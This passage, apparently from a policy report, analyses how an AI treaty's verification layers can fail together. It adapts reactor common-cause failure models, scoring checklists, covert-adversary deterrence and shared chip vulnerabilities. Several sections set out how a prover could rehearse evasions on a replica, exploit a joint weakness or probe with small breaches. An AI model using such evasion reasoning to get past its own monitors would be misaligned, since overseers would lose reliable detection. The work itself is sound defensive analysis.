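The models so far describe equipment that fails by accident. Pumps break down at a roughly steady rate, and the causes of last year's failures are a fair guide to next year's. But a prover that wants to cheat would search for a single cause that defeats all the layers at once, and would violate the agreement only after finding one. Past failures, and any β or alpha factor based on them, might therefore be of little use in predicting the next violation, which is the most serious objection to using reliability models for an AI agreement.

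Terrorism analysts have already debated this. After the September 11 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods from reactor risk assessment. Its formula multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and the consequences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, call this approach unjustified in general, because terrorists study their options before choosing one.

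The middle term of that formula, the probability of success given an attack, corresponds to a miss probability. If the chance of success varies from day to day and the attacker waits until it reaches some threshold, a patient attacker will succeed more often than a hasty one against the same defences. The term therefore has no definite value until the analyst specifies how long the attacker is willing to wait.

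Records of earlier attacks can also mislead. In a made-up example from Brown and Cox, a defender has data on 2,111 attacks, in which type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B 11%. Type B nevertheless works better for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who saw only the overall rates might strengthen the defences against A, and a verifier that pooled its tests across skilled and unskilled testers could make the same mistake.

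### A miss probability as a credence

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, had already answered part of this objection. They argue that "deliberate" describes how a failure comes about, and that a system's owner is still uncertain whether the next attack will succeed. Probability can express that uncertainty if it means strength of belief. But they concede that extrapolating from statistics is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. A prover under an AI treaty would be an adversary of this kind.

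In the running example, the shared term βp was 0.01. Against a deliberate prover, this number is best read as the verifier's credence that a joint evasion exists, meaning a way to violate the agreement that gets past every layer. It does not mean that one violation in a hundred will escape. If a joint evasion exists and the prover has it, nearly every violation that uses it will escape. If none exists, the verifier will catch nearly all violations.

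Waiting can test a failure rate, but it can't test the credence that the prover has a working evasion, because a prover with one leaves the same clean record as a prover that complies. The credence should also change over time. If the prover has a 1% chance of finding a joint evasion each year and the verifier never fixes anything, the probability that the prover has one reaches 9.6% after ten years.

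Littlewood and Strigini think rough probabilities are still useful for comparing designs, because some comparisons hold over a wide range of values. In the running example, halving the shared term helps more than adding a fourth layer whether that term is 0.01 or 0.05, so a verifier can choose between these changes without knowing which value is right.

In a follow-up, Brown and Cox say that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be worse than useless when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't. They propose that the defender list the probabilities the attacker could plausibly hold and choose the defence whose worst case is least bad. The two positions are compatible because a verifier can reasonably hold a 1% credence about its own system but cannot assume that the prover shares it.

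### Rehearsing in secret

A prover could build a replica of a monitored data centre, including the verification devices, and test evasions on it. The prover would lose little from a failed trial, and nobody would be alerted. Suppose the verifier assigns a 1% probability to the existence of a joint evasion, and the prover's trials would reveal with certainty whether one exists. In 99 cases out of 100, the prover finds nothing and complies, and in the remaining case it violates the agreement undetected. The verifier's headline detection rate is 98.9%, but it detects none of the violations that actually happen.

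The harm from the rehearsal depends on what the prover would have done without it. If the prover would have cheated anyway, it would have escaped detection about 1.1% of the time, so the rehearsal hardly changes the chance of an undetected violation. If fear of exposure would have deterred the prover, it now cheats in one case out of a hundred and always succeeds.

Brown and Cox see a benefit in well-informed attackers, because such attackers skip some attacks they would otherwise try. In their example, an attacker has one plan with a 30% chance of success and another with a 60% chance. Without research, it always tries the better plan. If it can find out beforehand whether each plan will work, it attacks only 72% of the time. Brown and Cox call this the lowest risk to the defender, but every one of those attacks succeeds, so by their own figures the chance of a successful attack rises from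 60% to 72%. If a single hidden violation of an AI agreement could do great harm, fewer attempts would do little to make up for that rise.

The verifier's probability estimate also has to account for every evasion the prover might find. If analysts give each of twenty tactics an independent 1% chance of defeating all the layers, the probability that at least one works is about 18%. Many of the twenty would probably be variations on the same idea, which would lower the figure.

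Rehearsals are less informative when the replica differs from the real installation. Suppose a working evasion passes a trial on the replica 95% of the time, and one that would fail in reality passes 2% of the time. Starting from a 1% chance that the evasion works, a prover that sees it pass should raise this to

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

It would still face a 68% chance of exposure. Repeating the trial on the same replica might not help much, because any mistake in the replica would be present in every trial.

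The verifier therefore benefits if the prover cannot copy the installation exactly. This is hard to achieve with the open, mutually vetted designs that Baker and colleagues recommend, because vetting the devices would help the prover build an accurate replica.

### Standing weaknesses and sampling luck

A violation can escape because of a standing weakness, which can be exploited every time, or because the verifier's random checks happened to miss it. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) draws a related distinction for safety systems with two channels. It assumes that the more complex channel contains faults and gives it a failure rate. The other channel is so simple that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect, and the uncertainty is about whether it is. A very simple network tap might support a similar claim, but software that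 interprets power readings probably would not.

Let s be the probability that the prover has a standing weakness that defeats every layer. Let r be the probability that, without one, a single violation gets past all the layers by luck. If the prover commits n violations and the verifier draws a fresh random sample each time, the chance that all of them escape is

joint miss = s + (1 − s)rⁿ

The table uses s = 0.01 and r = 0.05. The last column shows the result if an analyst attributed the entire figure for one violation, 0.0595, to luck.

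| Violations | Chance that all escape | Same, if every miss were luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0595 | 0.0595 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0035 |
| 3 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | below 10⁻¹² |

A forbidden training run that lasts for months gives the verifier many chances to sample it, so luck soon stops hiding it and r matters little for large violations. But the standing weakness stays at 0.01 however long the run lasts. By the third violation, the analyst who attributed everything to luck is wrong by a factor of nearly fifty.

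A prover can also learn from its own successes. If it starts with the verifier's estimates and one violation escapes detection, it should raise its probability that a standing weakness exists from 1% to 17%. That probability rises to 80% after two escapes and 99% after three, when the verifier's chance of catching a fourth violation is about 1.2%. A prover can therefore use small breaches of the real agreement as rehearsals, although the first has a 94% chance of being detected. The prover might accept that risk if the breach were small enough to pass off as a mistake, so the verifier has reason to investigate small breaches thoroughly.

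The formula also requires that the prover has no control over the draws. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) studies audits that check a random sample of a private dataset. The owner first registers a cryptographic fingerprint of every item, and a public source of random numbers then determines which items the owner must reveal. In the paper's example, ten of the dataset's 1,000 items are bad and the auditor sees 10% of the dataset, so the owner escapes detection with probability 0.35. That probability rises to 0.88 if the owner can secretly register five versions of the dataset and show only the one with the most favourable sample.

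Repetition helps the owner here because the failed attempts stay hidden. If a single attempt is caught with probability P, the chance that at least one of g hidden attempts escapes is 1 − P^g, which grows with g. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the owner register with several independent servers under a name the parties agreed on in advance. An honest server accepts only one version under each name, and the auditor requires receipts from all the servers, so one honest server is enough. An AI verifier would need a similar rule to stop a prover from resubmitting its records until it got a convenient sample.

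Even perfectly random sampling tests only what is on the list. Karamuk and colleagues say their protocol cannot show that the owner left nothing out. In an AI agreement, sampling from a declared list therefore cannot detect a hidden data centre.

### An adversary that has to stay hidden

A government that wants to cheat while remaining in the agreement has to avoid exposure. Cryptographers call this kind of opponent a covert adversary. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell define it as one that will break the rules in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They think the description fits many commercial, political and diplomatic settings. They measure security by the deterrence factor, ε, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. An attempt that goes undetected may still succeed.

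Because the prover needs secrecy, it cannot use crude tactics such as disconnecting a sensor or turning inspectors away. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The prover would instead have to make every device produce believable readings for as long as the violation lasted. The verifier can detect the violation if any layer works even once.

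This reply to the objection is good, but its strength depends on how much extra work each layer creates for the prover. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the thirteen root servers that help translate internet addresses. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, attacking all thirteen takes about thirteen times as much effort as attacking one. If they all contain the same flaw, attacking the other twelve takes almost no extra effort. Likewise, extra verification layers make cheating harder only to the extent that the prover needs a new trick for each. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others.

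Rehearsal does not weaken Aumann and Lindell's guarantee in the same way. In their basic protocol, one party sends two encrypted copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it. A cheater has a one-in-two chance of being caught, or nine in ten with ten copies. The cheater has to send the copies before knowing which will be opened, so this probability, called the deterrence factor, applies to every strategy, including one the adversary has tested for years.

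The 98.9% for the running example averages over cases in which a joint evasion exists and cases in which none does, so it is not a deterrence factor in this sense. A prover that has the evasion faces almost no risk. Aumann and Lindell considered a definition that would have relied on honest parties analysing the messages they received, but rejected it partly because an adversary would know the tests and might get around them. Verification software that looks for suspicious patterns in traffic or power use has the same problem.

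A verifier could make evasion harder by making choices that the prover cannot predict. Suppose it has four differently designed taps and picks one at random each month, after the prover has committed to that month's workload. An evasion that defeats only one design would escape for five months with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If the verifier used only that design, the evasion would work every time. The verifier could also have the prover keep sealed records and examine them years later with new software, which the prover could not have tested its evasion against. Neither measure would help against an evasion that worked on all four designs and left nothing incriminating in the records.

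### When 98.9% detection is enough

Let P be the chance that the verifier exposes a violation, L the cost to the prover if that happens, and G the prover's gain if it escapes. Cheating does not pay when

P × L > (1 − P) × G

Karamuk and colleagues use an equivalent condition, as does *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for making companies in a supply chain accountable. At 98.9% detection, the condition holds if the gain is less than about 90 times the cost. If the layers were independent, detection would be 99.9% and the limit would be 999 times the cost. The table shows how this limit changes with the prover's situation.

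| Situation | Chance of exposure | Largest deterred gain, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers, no rehearsal | 99.9% | 999 |
| β = 0.1, no rehearsal | 98.9% | 90 |
| One successful trial on the imperfect replica | 68% | 2.1 |
| β = 0.1, half of all true alarms dismissed as malfunctions | 49% | 0.98 |
| A fully tested joint evasion | about 0% | 0 |

For most plausible gains and losses, the difference between the first two rows doesn't matter. If the prover would lose half as much from exposure as it would gain by escaping detection, 67% detection is enough to deter it. The difference matters only when the gain is between roughly 90 and 999 times the loss. A government that expected a decisive military advantage and only mild sanctions might be in that range. At a ratio of 200, deterrence would require 99.5% detection. An analyst who multiplied the miss probabilities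 would think the regime was good enough, but a shared term of 0.01 limits detection to 99%, however many layers are added.

Whether an alarm leads to a finding of guilt has a much larger effect. If the prover can persuade others that half of the true alarms were malfunctions, its chance of exposure falls to 49%, and it is deterred only if it would lose at least slightly more from exposure than it would gain by escaping. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a version of the covert model in which an honest party can produce a certificate proving that a particular party cheated, without revealing any honest party's private data. Such evidence would make an alarm harder to dismiss and could also raise L, since other states would have better grounds for joining sanctions.

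The condition assumes that a prover loses its gain when it is caught. It might keep G if the verifier discovered a forbidden training run only after the prover had finished the model and copied it elsewhere. The prover would still incur L, so deterrence would require L > G/P. At 98.9% detection, L would have to exceed 1.01 times G, instead of about a ninetieth of it. Finding the violation early enough to stop it would do more for deterrence than removing every shared failure.

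*ECO/CPO-DAG* also states that its version of the condition assumes a risk-neutral party that makes a single decision. A government needs less deterring if it is cautious or expects to deal with the same partners for decades. It needs more if the gain from a single violation would last long afterward, as a lead in AI could.

If the prover cannot find out whether a joint evasion exists, and its gain from cheating is less than about 90 times what it would lose if exposed, a 99% ceiling does little harm, because the prover has good reason not to cheat. Once the prover has found an evasion and tested it thoroughly, no sanction deters it, since it doesn't expect to be caught. The remaining risk to the verifier is s, the probability that the prover has such an evasion. A risk of 1% may be acceptable for a rule on disclosing training compute but far too high for a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe,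 where one undetected violation could do much more damage.

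## Scoring dependence by checklist when no failures are on record

No AI agreement with several verification layers is in force, so nobody has a record of joint misses from which to estimate β or the chance that a prover has a joint evasion. Reactor analysts face the same problem when a plant installs equipment with no operating history. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC guidelines that supplied the generic alpha factors, lets them fall back on a bounding value, a generic value from other equipment, or structured judgement. Whichever they use, they should carry the uncertainty in the parameter through to the final result.

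In the running example, the bounding value of β = 1 gives a joint miss probability of 10%, while the generic alpha factors give 0.85%.

Accounting for uncertainty in β also raises the estimated joint miss probability a little. Suppose the middle estimate of β is 0.1, with a plausible range from 0.033 to 0.3. The joint miss probability for three layers then ranges from 0.4% to 3.0%. If β follows the lognormal distribution that risk analysts usually assume, the average is about 1.3%, a quarter more than the 1.07% at the middle estimate. The average is higher because β could be much further above the middle estimate than below it.

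NUREG/CR-5485 has screening values that help analysts decide which groups need better numbers. The analyst gives every group a deliberately high chance of total failure, as a share of one component's failure probability, and then refines the estimates only for groups that still matter. For three components of which one has to work, the share is about 0.08 if engineers test them together and 0.03 if they stagger the tests. In the running example, these shares give joint miss probabilities of 0.88% and 0.39%. The values are meant to be high for pumps and valves, but they could easily be too low for devices that a government is trying to defeat, so the only safe screening value against a prover is 1.

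For structured judgement, the guidelines use matrices that list causes of failure along one side and defences along the other. The analyst marks how strongly each defence works against each cause. In the example of the three pumps and the procedure that names the wrong oil, a separate procedure for each pump would be a strong defence against the wrong oil but useless against a flood, while walls between the pumps would be a strong defence only against the flood. A treaty designer could fill in the same kind of matrix. Buying the tap and the sensors from separate suppliers would protect against a firmware flaw, but not against a false declaration that happens to fit both sets of readings. The matrix is good for finding causes that nobody has guarded against, but it does not produce a β.

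### From grades to a beta factor

Methods that turn an assessment of defences into a β appeared in 1987. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found 20 beta-factor models, nine of which work this way and need no failure data. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) compares two of the earliest methods.

In B. D. Johnston's method, the assessor scores 19 defences between 0 (strong) and 1 (weak) and multiplies the scores to get β. Shorthill and colleagues point out that one good score can offset many bad ones. If 18 defences barely exist and score 0.99, and the last scores 0.1, β is only 0.083. β also depends far too much on the number of defences. An assessor who scored all 19 at 0.5 would get a β of about two in a million, and splitting any defence in two would lower it further.

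R. A. Humphreys's method adds the scores instead. The assessor grades each of eight factors from A (poor) to E (ideal), adds up the corresponding points and divides the total by 51,000.

| Factor | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 1800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Separation | 2400 | 577 | 139 | 33 | 8 |
| Understanding of the design | 1800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
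| Analysis | 1800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Operator interaction | 3000 | 721 | 173 | 42 | 10 |
| Safety culture | 1500 | 360 | 87 | 21 | 5 |
| Environmental control | 1800 | 433 | 104 | 25 | 6 |
| Environmental tests | 1200 | 288 | 69 | 17 | 4 |

Reliability engineers supplied the weights, and Humphreys set the ends of the scale to match values in the literature. V. P. Brand later revised the method as the Unified Partial Method, which keeps the same eight areas and adds guidance on grading. It also has a version for whole systems, in which the assessment limits the reliability an analyst may claim. That version may suit an AI agreement better, because the verification layers differ so much that a single β is awkward.

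Each step between grades divides the points by about 4.2, so the four steps from A to E cover a 300-fold range. The next table applies this to three layers that each miss 10% of violations, assuming every factor has the same grade.

| Grade on every factor | β | Joint miss, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 3.0% |
| B | 0.072 | 0.80% |
| C | 0.017 | 0.27% |
| D | 0.004 | 0.14% |
| E | 0.001 | 0.11% |

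Because the points rise steeply, the worst grade dominates the sum. A system with an E on everything except operator interaction, where it has an A (the worst grade), gets a β of 0.06, sixty times the best possible value. A system with an A on everything except one E cannot get below 0.24. This suits verification, where a prover will look for the weakest point. The opposite happens when the assessor multiplies.

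### Why software needs a different scale

Humphreys designed his table for hardware, and its maximum of 0.3 is too low for software because devices that run identical code share its defects. Shorthill and colleagues therefore set the limits at 0.001 and 0.999 and put more weight on diversity and human interaction. They also replaced physical separation with input similarity, because moving a computer to another room does not change its code.

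The example is a digital reactor shutdown system with four divisions, each of which has two identical processors and reads its own sensors. For the group of all eight processors, the scores give a β of 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. The two processors in each division also form their own group, with a software β of 0.568. The two software values add up to 0.997, so under the model, nearly every software failure has a shared cause.

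Different inputs matter because a software failure needs both a hidden defect and an event that triggers it. Processors with the same defect may fail at different times if they read different sensors. A verifier should be careful about claiming this benefit. In the earlier example of firmware that drops readings under heavy load, the tap and the power sensor measure different things, but the large undeclared training run triggers the defect in both.

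### Points and lookup tables in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-6, part of the standard for electronic control systems, builds on Humphreys's method. Its checklist covers specific measures, grouped under headings such as separation, diversity, complexity and maturity of the design, analysis of past failures, procedures, training, and control and testing of the environment. Each measure in place earns points, which differ between logic units and sensors. A high total means good defences.

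The assessor then looks up β in a table with four bands. The values run from about 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from about 1% to 10% for sensors. For three layers that each miss 10% of violations, the sensor range gives joint miss probabilities between 0.20% and 1.07%. The bands make the result easy to reproduce, but a single point can double β if it moves the total across a boundary.

Annex D uses one β for dangerous faults that self-tests reveal and another for those that stay hidden. As Govardhan Rao and colleagues write it, the rate of common-cause failures is

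λ_CC = β × λ_DU + β_D × λ_DD

where λ_DU is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and λ_DD the rate of detected ones. Frequent self-tests can lower β_D, because they may reveal a problem in the first device before it reaches the second. The same distinction is useful for a network tap. A tap that reports its own fault gives the verifier a chance to investigate or demand a pause, whereas one that keeps sending normal-looking data produces a miss.

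The standard is of limited use to a treaty analyst because its numbers are for hardware and it handles software mainly by prescribing good development practices. Govardhan Rao and colleagues also find the method so general that each industry has to work out the details itself.

### How far to trust the scores

The evidence that these scores predict failures is thin. Humphreys matched the ends of his scale to reported values, which shows that the range is realistic for industrial hardware, but not that a system with a B on separation has more shared failures than one with a C. Shorthill and colleagues used the method because they lacked failure records, so they did not test their software scores against any. They hope industry partners will supply some.

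In a direct test of the checklist, several teams would score equipment with a long operating history without seeing its failure record, and an analyst would compare their β values with the record and with one another. Without a failure record for AI verification, teams could at least score the same proposed design now and compare their β values with one another.

Under Humphreys's tables, if two assessors differ by one grade on all eight factors, their values of β differ by a factor of about four. Disagreement on a single factor can matter nearly as much. In the reactor example, the hardware β of 0.045 comes mostly from an A for understanding, which contributes 1,800 of the 2,317 points. An assessor who gave understanding a B would get 0.019, and one who gave it a C would get 0.012.

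Shorthill and colleagues give eight identical processors with four sources of input an A+ for input similarity, but their own guide appears to assign a B. With a B, the software β would be 0.37 instead of 0.43. The difference is small, and probably typical of the errors analysts make when applying a long scoring guide by hand.

### Weights from data in the partial alpha-factor model

O'Connor and Mosleh proposed the partial alpha-factor model, which keeps the checklist's questions about what components share but takes the weights from data, with separate alpha factors for each coupling factor. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory compared it with the general dependency model, a more elaborate network of causes, component weaknesses and coupling strengths, in a 2021 report for the NRC, *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*.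 They preferred the partial alpha-factor model based on the available data, the software work required and ease of use.

The analyst adds up contributions from the coupling factors that the components actually share:

α′_k = Σ γ_i × α_k,i

γ_i is the fraction of failure events that could have spread through coupling factor i. The partial alpha factor α_k,i is the fraction of those events that disabled exactly k components. The formula applies to shared failures, where k is at least 2, and α′_1 is the remainder.

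Suppose a tap and a power sensor share firmware, a hardware supplier and a maintenance team. The numbers below are invented.

| Coupling factor | γ, events that could spread this way | α_2, share of those that did | Contribution to α′_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Hardware supplier | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Maintenance team | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

The total, α′_2, is 0.048. If each device misses 10% of violations, the formula for simultaneous tests gives a 1.74% chance that both miss the same violation. With separate firmware, α′_2 falls to 0.018 and that chance falls to 1.28%, compared with 1% if the devices were independent. The designer can weigh that improvement against the effort of vetting a second body of code.

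Separating γ from α also helps when nobody has seen a joint failure. A verifier could estimate γ by testing one layer at a time and investigating the cause of each miss. If 30 of 100 misses by the tap came from its firmware, γ for firmware would be about 0.3. The verifier would then have to rely on judgement only for α, the chance that such a fault also disables the sensors.

Ma and colleagues say that to use this approach, the NRC would have to calculate new parameters, change its software, and examine every group of components in its plant models to see which coupling factors apply. They warn that the decision whether to include maintenance that crosses system boundaries could have very large consequences. An AI verifier would face the same decision if one team serviced devices from several layers. Dividing the data by coupling factor also leaves less data in each category, a problem Wishart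 and colleagues found when dividing data by cause.

### A checklist for verification layers

The checklist below illustrates how Humphreys's idea of adding up points could be applied to pairs of verification layers. The weights are guesses, not based on any published source or data. A pair gets full points for an item the layers share completely, a quarter of the points for one they share in part, and none if they use separate versions. The quarter is close to one step on Humphreys's scale. Every pair also gets one point for causes nobody has thought of. Dividing the total by 100 gives β, so a pair that shares everything reaches Humphreys's maximum of 0.3.

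| Item | Points | Which layers could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's declarations | 6 | Attestation, taps and sensors, since each compares its evidence with the declared work |
| Analysis cluster | 5 | Taps and sensors, and attestation if the same computers check its records |
| Firmware | 5 | Taps, sensors and other monitoring devices |
| Signing keys | 4 | All devices whose records one authority signs |
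| Chip vendor or factory | 3 | Attestation, monitoring devices and the analysis cluster |
| Staff | 3 | Devices with the same installers, or layers that the same employees could betray or expose |
| Site access | 2 | Taps, sensors and interviews |
| Test team | 1 | Any layers that the same people try to defeat |

Several of these dependencies follow from the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose. Analysing network traffic and checking the sensors' evidence both require a small trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides can physically secure. If one cluster did both jobs, a prover that corrupted it could make both layers miss a violation. Both layers also check their evidence against the same declaration.

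A shared test team is a less obvious coupling factor, since testers do not make a device fail. But if the same people test two layers, they may overlook the same trick in both and leave both flaws unrepaired.

The two pairs in the next table are the tap with the sensors, and chip attestation with a whistleblower programme. The scores assume that the tap and the sensors share most of their support but have partly different firmware and suppliers.

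| Item | Tap with sensors | Attestation with whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's declarations | 6 | 0 |
| Analysis cluster | 5 | 0 |
| Firmware | 1.25 | 0 |
| Signing keys | 4 | 0 |
| Chip vendor or factory | 0.75 | 0 |
| Staff | 3 | 0.75 |
| Site access | 2 | 0 |
| Test team | 1 | 0 |
| Unlisted causes | 1 | 1 |
| β | 0.24 | 0.0175 |

Attestation and whistleblowers get a partial score for staff because a government with a few people loyal enough to tamper with chips may also have people who will keep quiet about the violation.

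If the tap and the sensors each miss 10% of violations, the joint miss probability is

0.024 + 0.076² ≈ 0.030

which is three times the figure under independence. If attestation also misses 10% and the whistleblower programme misses 60%, the shared part is 1.75% of attestation's misses, and the joint miss probability is

0.00175 + 0.09825 × 0.59825 ≈ 0.061

compared with 0.060 under independence. The second pair is almost independent but still misses twice as many violations, because whistleblowers are so unreliable on these assumptions. They would have to miss no more than about 29% of violations for attestation and whistleblowers to do as well together as the tap and the sensors. A low β is therefore a poor reason to choose a layer unless the layer also detects a reasonable share of violations.

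The guessed weights matter much more for the tap and the sensors than for attestation and whistleblowers. Doubling all of them except the point for unlisted causes raises the first pair's joint miss probability to 5.0%, and halving them lowers it to 2.0%. The second pair's stays between 6.0% and 6.1%.

### Adding a third layer

Pairwise scores can mislead when there are three layers and an alarm from any one is enough. Whatever all three share then matters most. The modified beta factor model that Shorthill and colleagues use can represent this because it lets a component belong to several groups, with a separate β for each.

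Suppose attestation joins the tap and the sensors as a third layer and shares with them only the declarations, the signing keys, the test team and the unlisted causes. These items make up 12 of the 24 points, so the three-layer group has a β of 0.12. The other 12 points belong to the tap and the sensors alone. If attestation also misses 10% of violations, the joint miss probability is about 1.4%. Assigning all 24 points to the three-layer group would raise it to 2.4%.

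This affects which repair is worth making. Giving the sensors their own analysis cluster would remove five points from the pair, but the figure for the three layers would stay at about 1.3%. Making attestation independent of the declarations would lower it to 0.8%. The verifier might do this by having the chips record how many operations they performed, then checking whether the total is too high for any permitted activity. Nuclear safeguards rules already count two devices as separate only if they share no way of failing.

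### Credences in place of percentages of misses

The checklist has a serious weakness when an adversary causes the failures. Its points are percentages of a layer's misses, but the shared term is better read as the verifier's credence that the prover can defeat both layers. If the tap misses 10% of violations, the six points for declarations amount to a 0.6% chance that the prover can construct a declaration that fits both the traffic and the power readings. An intelligence analyst might well think 5% more reasonable, which is above the 3% that the whole checklist allows for two layers that share everything.

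The old objection to treating shared failures as a fixed fraction of the total also seems decisive here. Better sampling would shrink the 0.6% without making the prover any less able to construct the declaration. The checklist is useful for finding dependencies and for comparing designs with similar miss probabilities. To estimate the joint miss probability, a verifier should ask experts directly about the shared causes.

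### What expert judgement would need

For each item, experts could estimate the probability that the prover can compromise it within the life of the agreement, and the probability that both layers miss the violation if the prover does so. The product of the two is the item's contribution to the shared term. The estimates for the tap and the sensors might look like this.

| Shared item | Prover can compromise it | Both layers then miss | Contribution |
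|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Analysis cluster | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Signing keys | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |

If no two of these capabilities tend to occur together, the contributions add up to about 2.8%, and the joint miss probability is 3.3%. Adding is appropriate because the prover needs only one route and the individual probabilities are small.

Some answers will contradict each other, and the organisers can check for this during the interview. An expert might say that the tap misses 10% of violations, that the sensors miss 20%, and that the tap would miss 60% of the violations that the sensors miss. Both would then miss 12% of violations, which is impossible because the tap misses only 10% in total. The expert then has to revise at least one of the figures.

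Testing the experts also helps. In Roger Cooke's method, experts give ranges for quantities that the organisers know but the experts do not. More weight goes to experts whose ranges are informative and contain the true value about as often as they should. For an AI agreement, some questions could be about the results of staged violations that the experts have not yet seen.

An overconfident expert is less likely to pass a longer test by luck. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time. With five questions, this expert has a 19% chance of getting at least four right and looking reliable. With ten, the chance of getting at least nine right is about 1%. Good answers about firmware would still be weak evidence that the same person can judge the loyalty of a foreign government's employees, so the organisers would probably need separate panels and separate test questions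 for the technical and personnel layers.

The experts should answer alone before they discuss their reasons, because a panel that talks first may converge on the view of its most senior member. The panel also needs both people who have broken into systems and people who have built them. Under a treaty, the choice of experts is political, because a government that wanted to keep verification cheap, or to leave itself room to cheat, would have a reason to nominate people who think shared failures are unlikely. Publishing each expert's range and reasons, rather than only an average, would make this easier to notice. If three experts put the chance that the tap and the sensors both miss a violation at 1.5%, 3% and 12%, the average is 5.5%, and a verifier that sees only the average cannot ask the third expert what the other two have overlooked.

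## Vulnerabilities shared by several hardware vendors as a base rate

Experts need past cases to estimate the chance that one flaw defeats both the tap and the sensors. Makers of security hardware have published their products' flaws for years, and some of those flaws affected several makers at once. The frequency of these shared flaws is a starting point for estimating α2 and α3 between devices from different suppliers.

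### Vendors' totals

Much of the relevant hardware supports confidential computing, a set of chip features that encrypt and isolate data during processing and sign statements about what ran. These features depend on a root of trust, the part of a system that checks the rest at startup. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's versions of these technologies. Intel (2026) has since published totals for 2023 to 2025.

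| Type of firmware | AMD, found internally | AMD, found by outsiders | Intel, found internally | Intel, found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 36 | 19 | 26 | 5 |
| Root of trust | 72 | 13 | 12 | 0 |

That makes 183 flaws in three years, assuming no flaw appears in both rows. Intel uses the comparison to promote its own products, and the two companies' figures are not fully comparable. AMD's security processor does more jobs than Intel's, such as generating random numbers, so it has more places for a flaw. Also, 2023 was the first full calendar year in which AMD published the flaws it found internally.

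The larger problem for estimating dependence is that the totals count each maker's flaws separately. A weakness in both companies' firmware would appear once under AMD and once under Intel, as if it were two unrelated flaws.

Reports also differ in what they count as one flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Intel roasts AMD and Nvidia in its latest product security report* (2025) first said that AMD had 78 vulnerabilities with no planned fix, then corrected this to six vulnerabilities affecting 78 products. In February 2026, according to SecurityWeek, AMD issued seven advisories covering more than 50 catalogued flaws. Estimating an alpha factor requires a count of causes, so AMD's six unfixed vulnerabilities would be six events, and the analyst would have to find out how many vendors each one affected.

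### Cases that affected several makers

The table lists a selection of well-known vulnerabilities, in components ranging from processors to the code that displays a logo when a computer starts.

| Date | Weakness | Makers affected | What they shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Spectre, in speculative execution | Intel, AMD, Arm | A design idea |
| November 2019 | Timing leaks in trusted platform modules | Intel, STMicroelectronics | A similar oversight in signing |
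| December 2023 | LogoFAIL, in boot-image parsers | Firmware suppliers AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, and PC makers that use their code | A feature, and suppliers |
| April 2024 | Heckler, against confidential computing | Intel, AMD | Trust in signals from the host computer |
| March 2025 | Login flaw in server-management firmware | Server makers including HPE, Asus and ASRock | A supplier, AMI |
| June 2025 | Flaw in trusted platform module code | Intel, AMD | A standard's reference code |
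| Autumn 2025 | Battering RAM, a physical attack | Intel, AMD | The DDR4 memory interface |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail, a physical attack | Intel, AMD, Nvidia | The DDR5 memory interface and an encryption mode |
| April 2026 | TDXRay, and a possible disclosure of SGX keys | Intel | No sharing documented |

The makers of the 2018 processors had all adopted speculative execution, in which a processor predicts which instructions come next and starts on them early to save time, but they had no faulty part in common. Meltdown, a related weakness published at the same time, affected Intel and some Arm designs but not AMD. Some makers may therefore be unaffected by a weakness even when they share the design idea behind it.

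A trusted platform module stores keys and records which software started a computer. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version despite its high security certification. The 2025 flaw in these modules came from sample code that a standards body publishes for manufacturers to build on. An error in such code can end up in the products of competing companies. An AI agreement that gave every supplier the same vetted reference design for its taps and sensors would take a similar risk.

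The 2025 physical attacks are the closest to what an AI treaty would face. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes an attack on hardware that is meant to protect data even from someone with full control of the machine. According to SC Media, Intel and AMD chips shared a weakness in that they used an encryption mode that always turns the same data into the same scrambled output. Nvidia's graphics chips were affected indirectly, because SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could use keys taken from the processors to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. A verifier that bought its processors from one company and its AI chips from another would still have had a single point of failure.

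The attack needs physical access and control of the operating system, and a prover that owns the data centre would have both. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand this kind of physical access. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers could extract signing keys even from fully updated machines.

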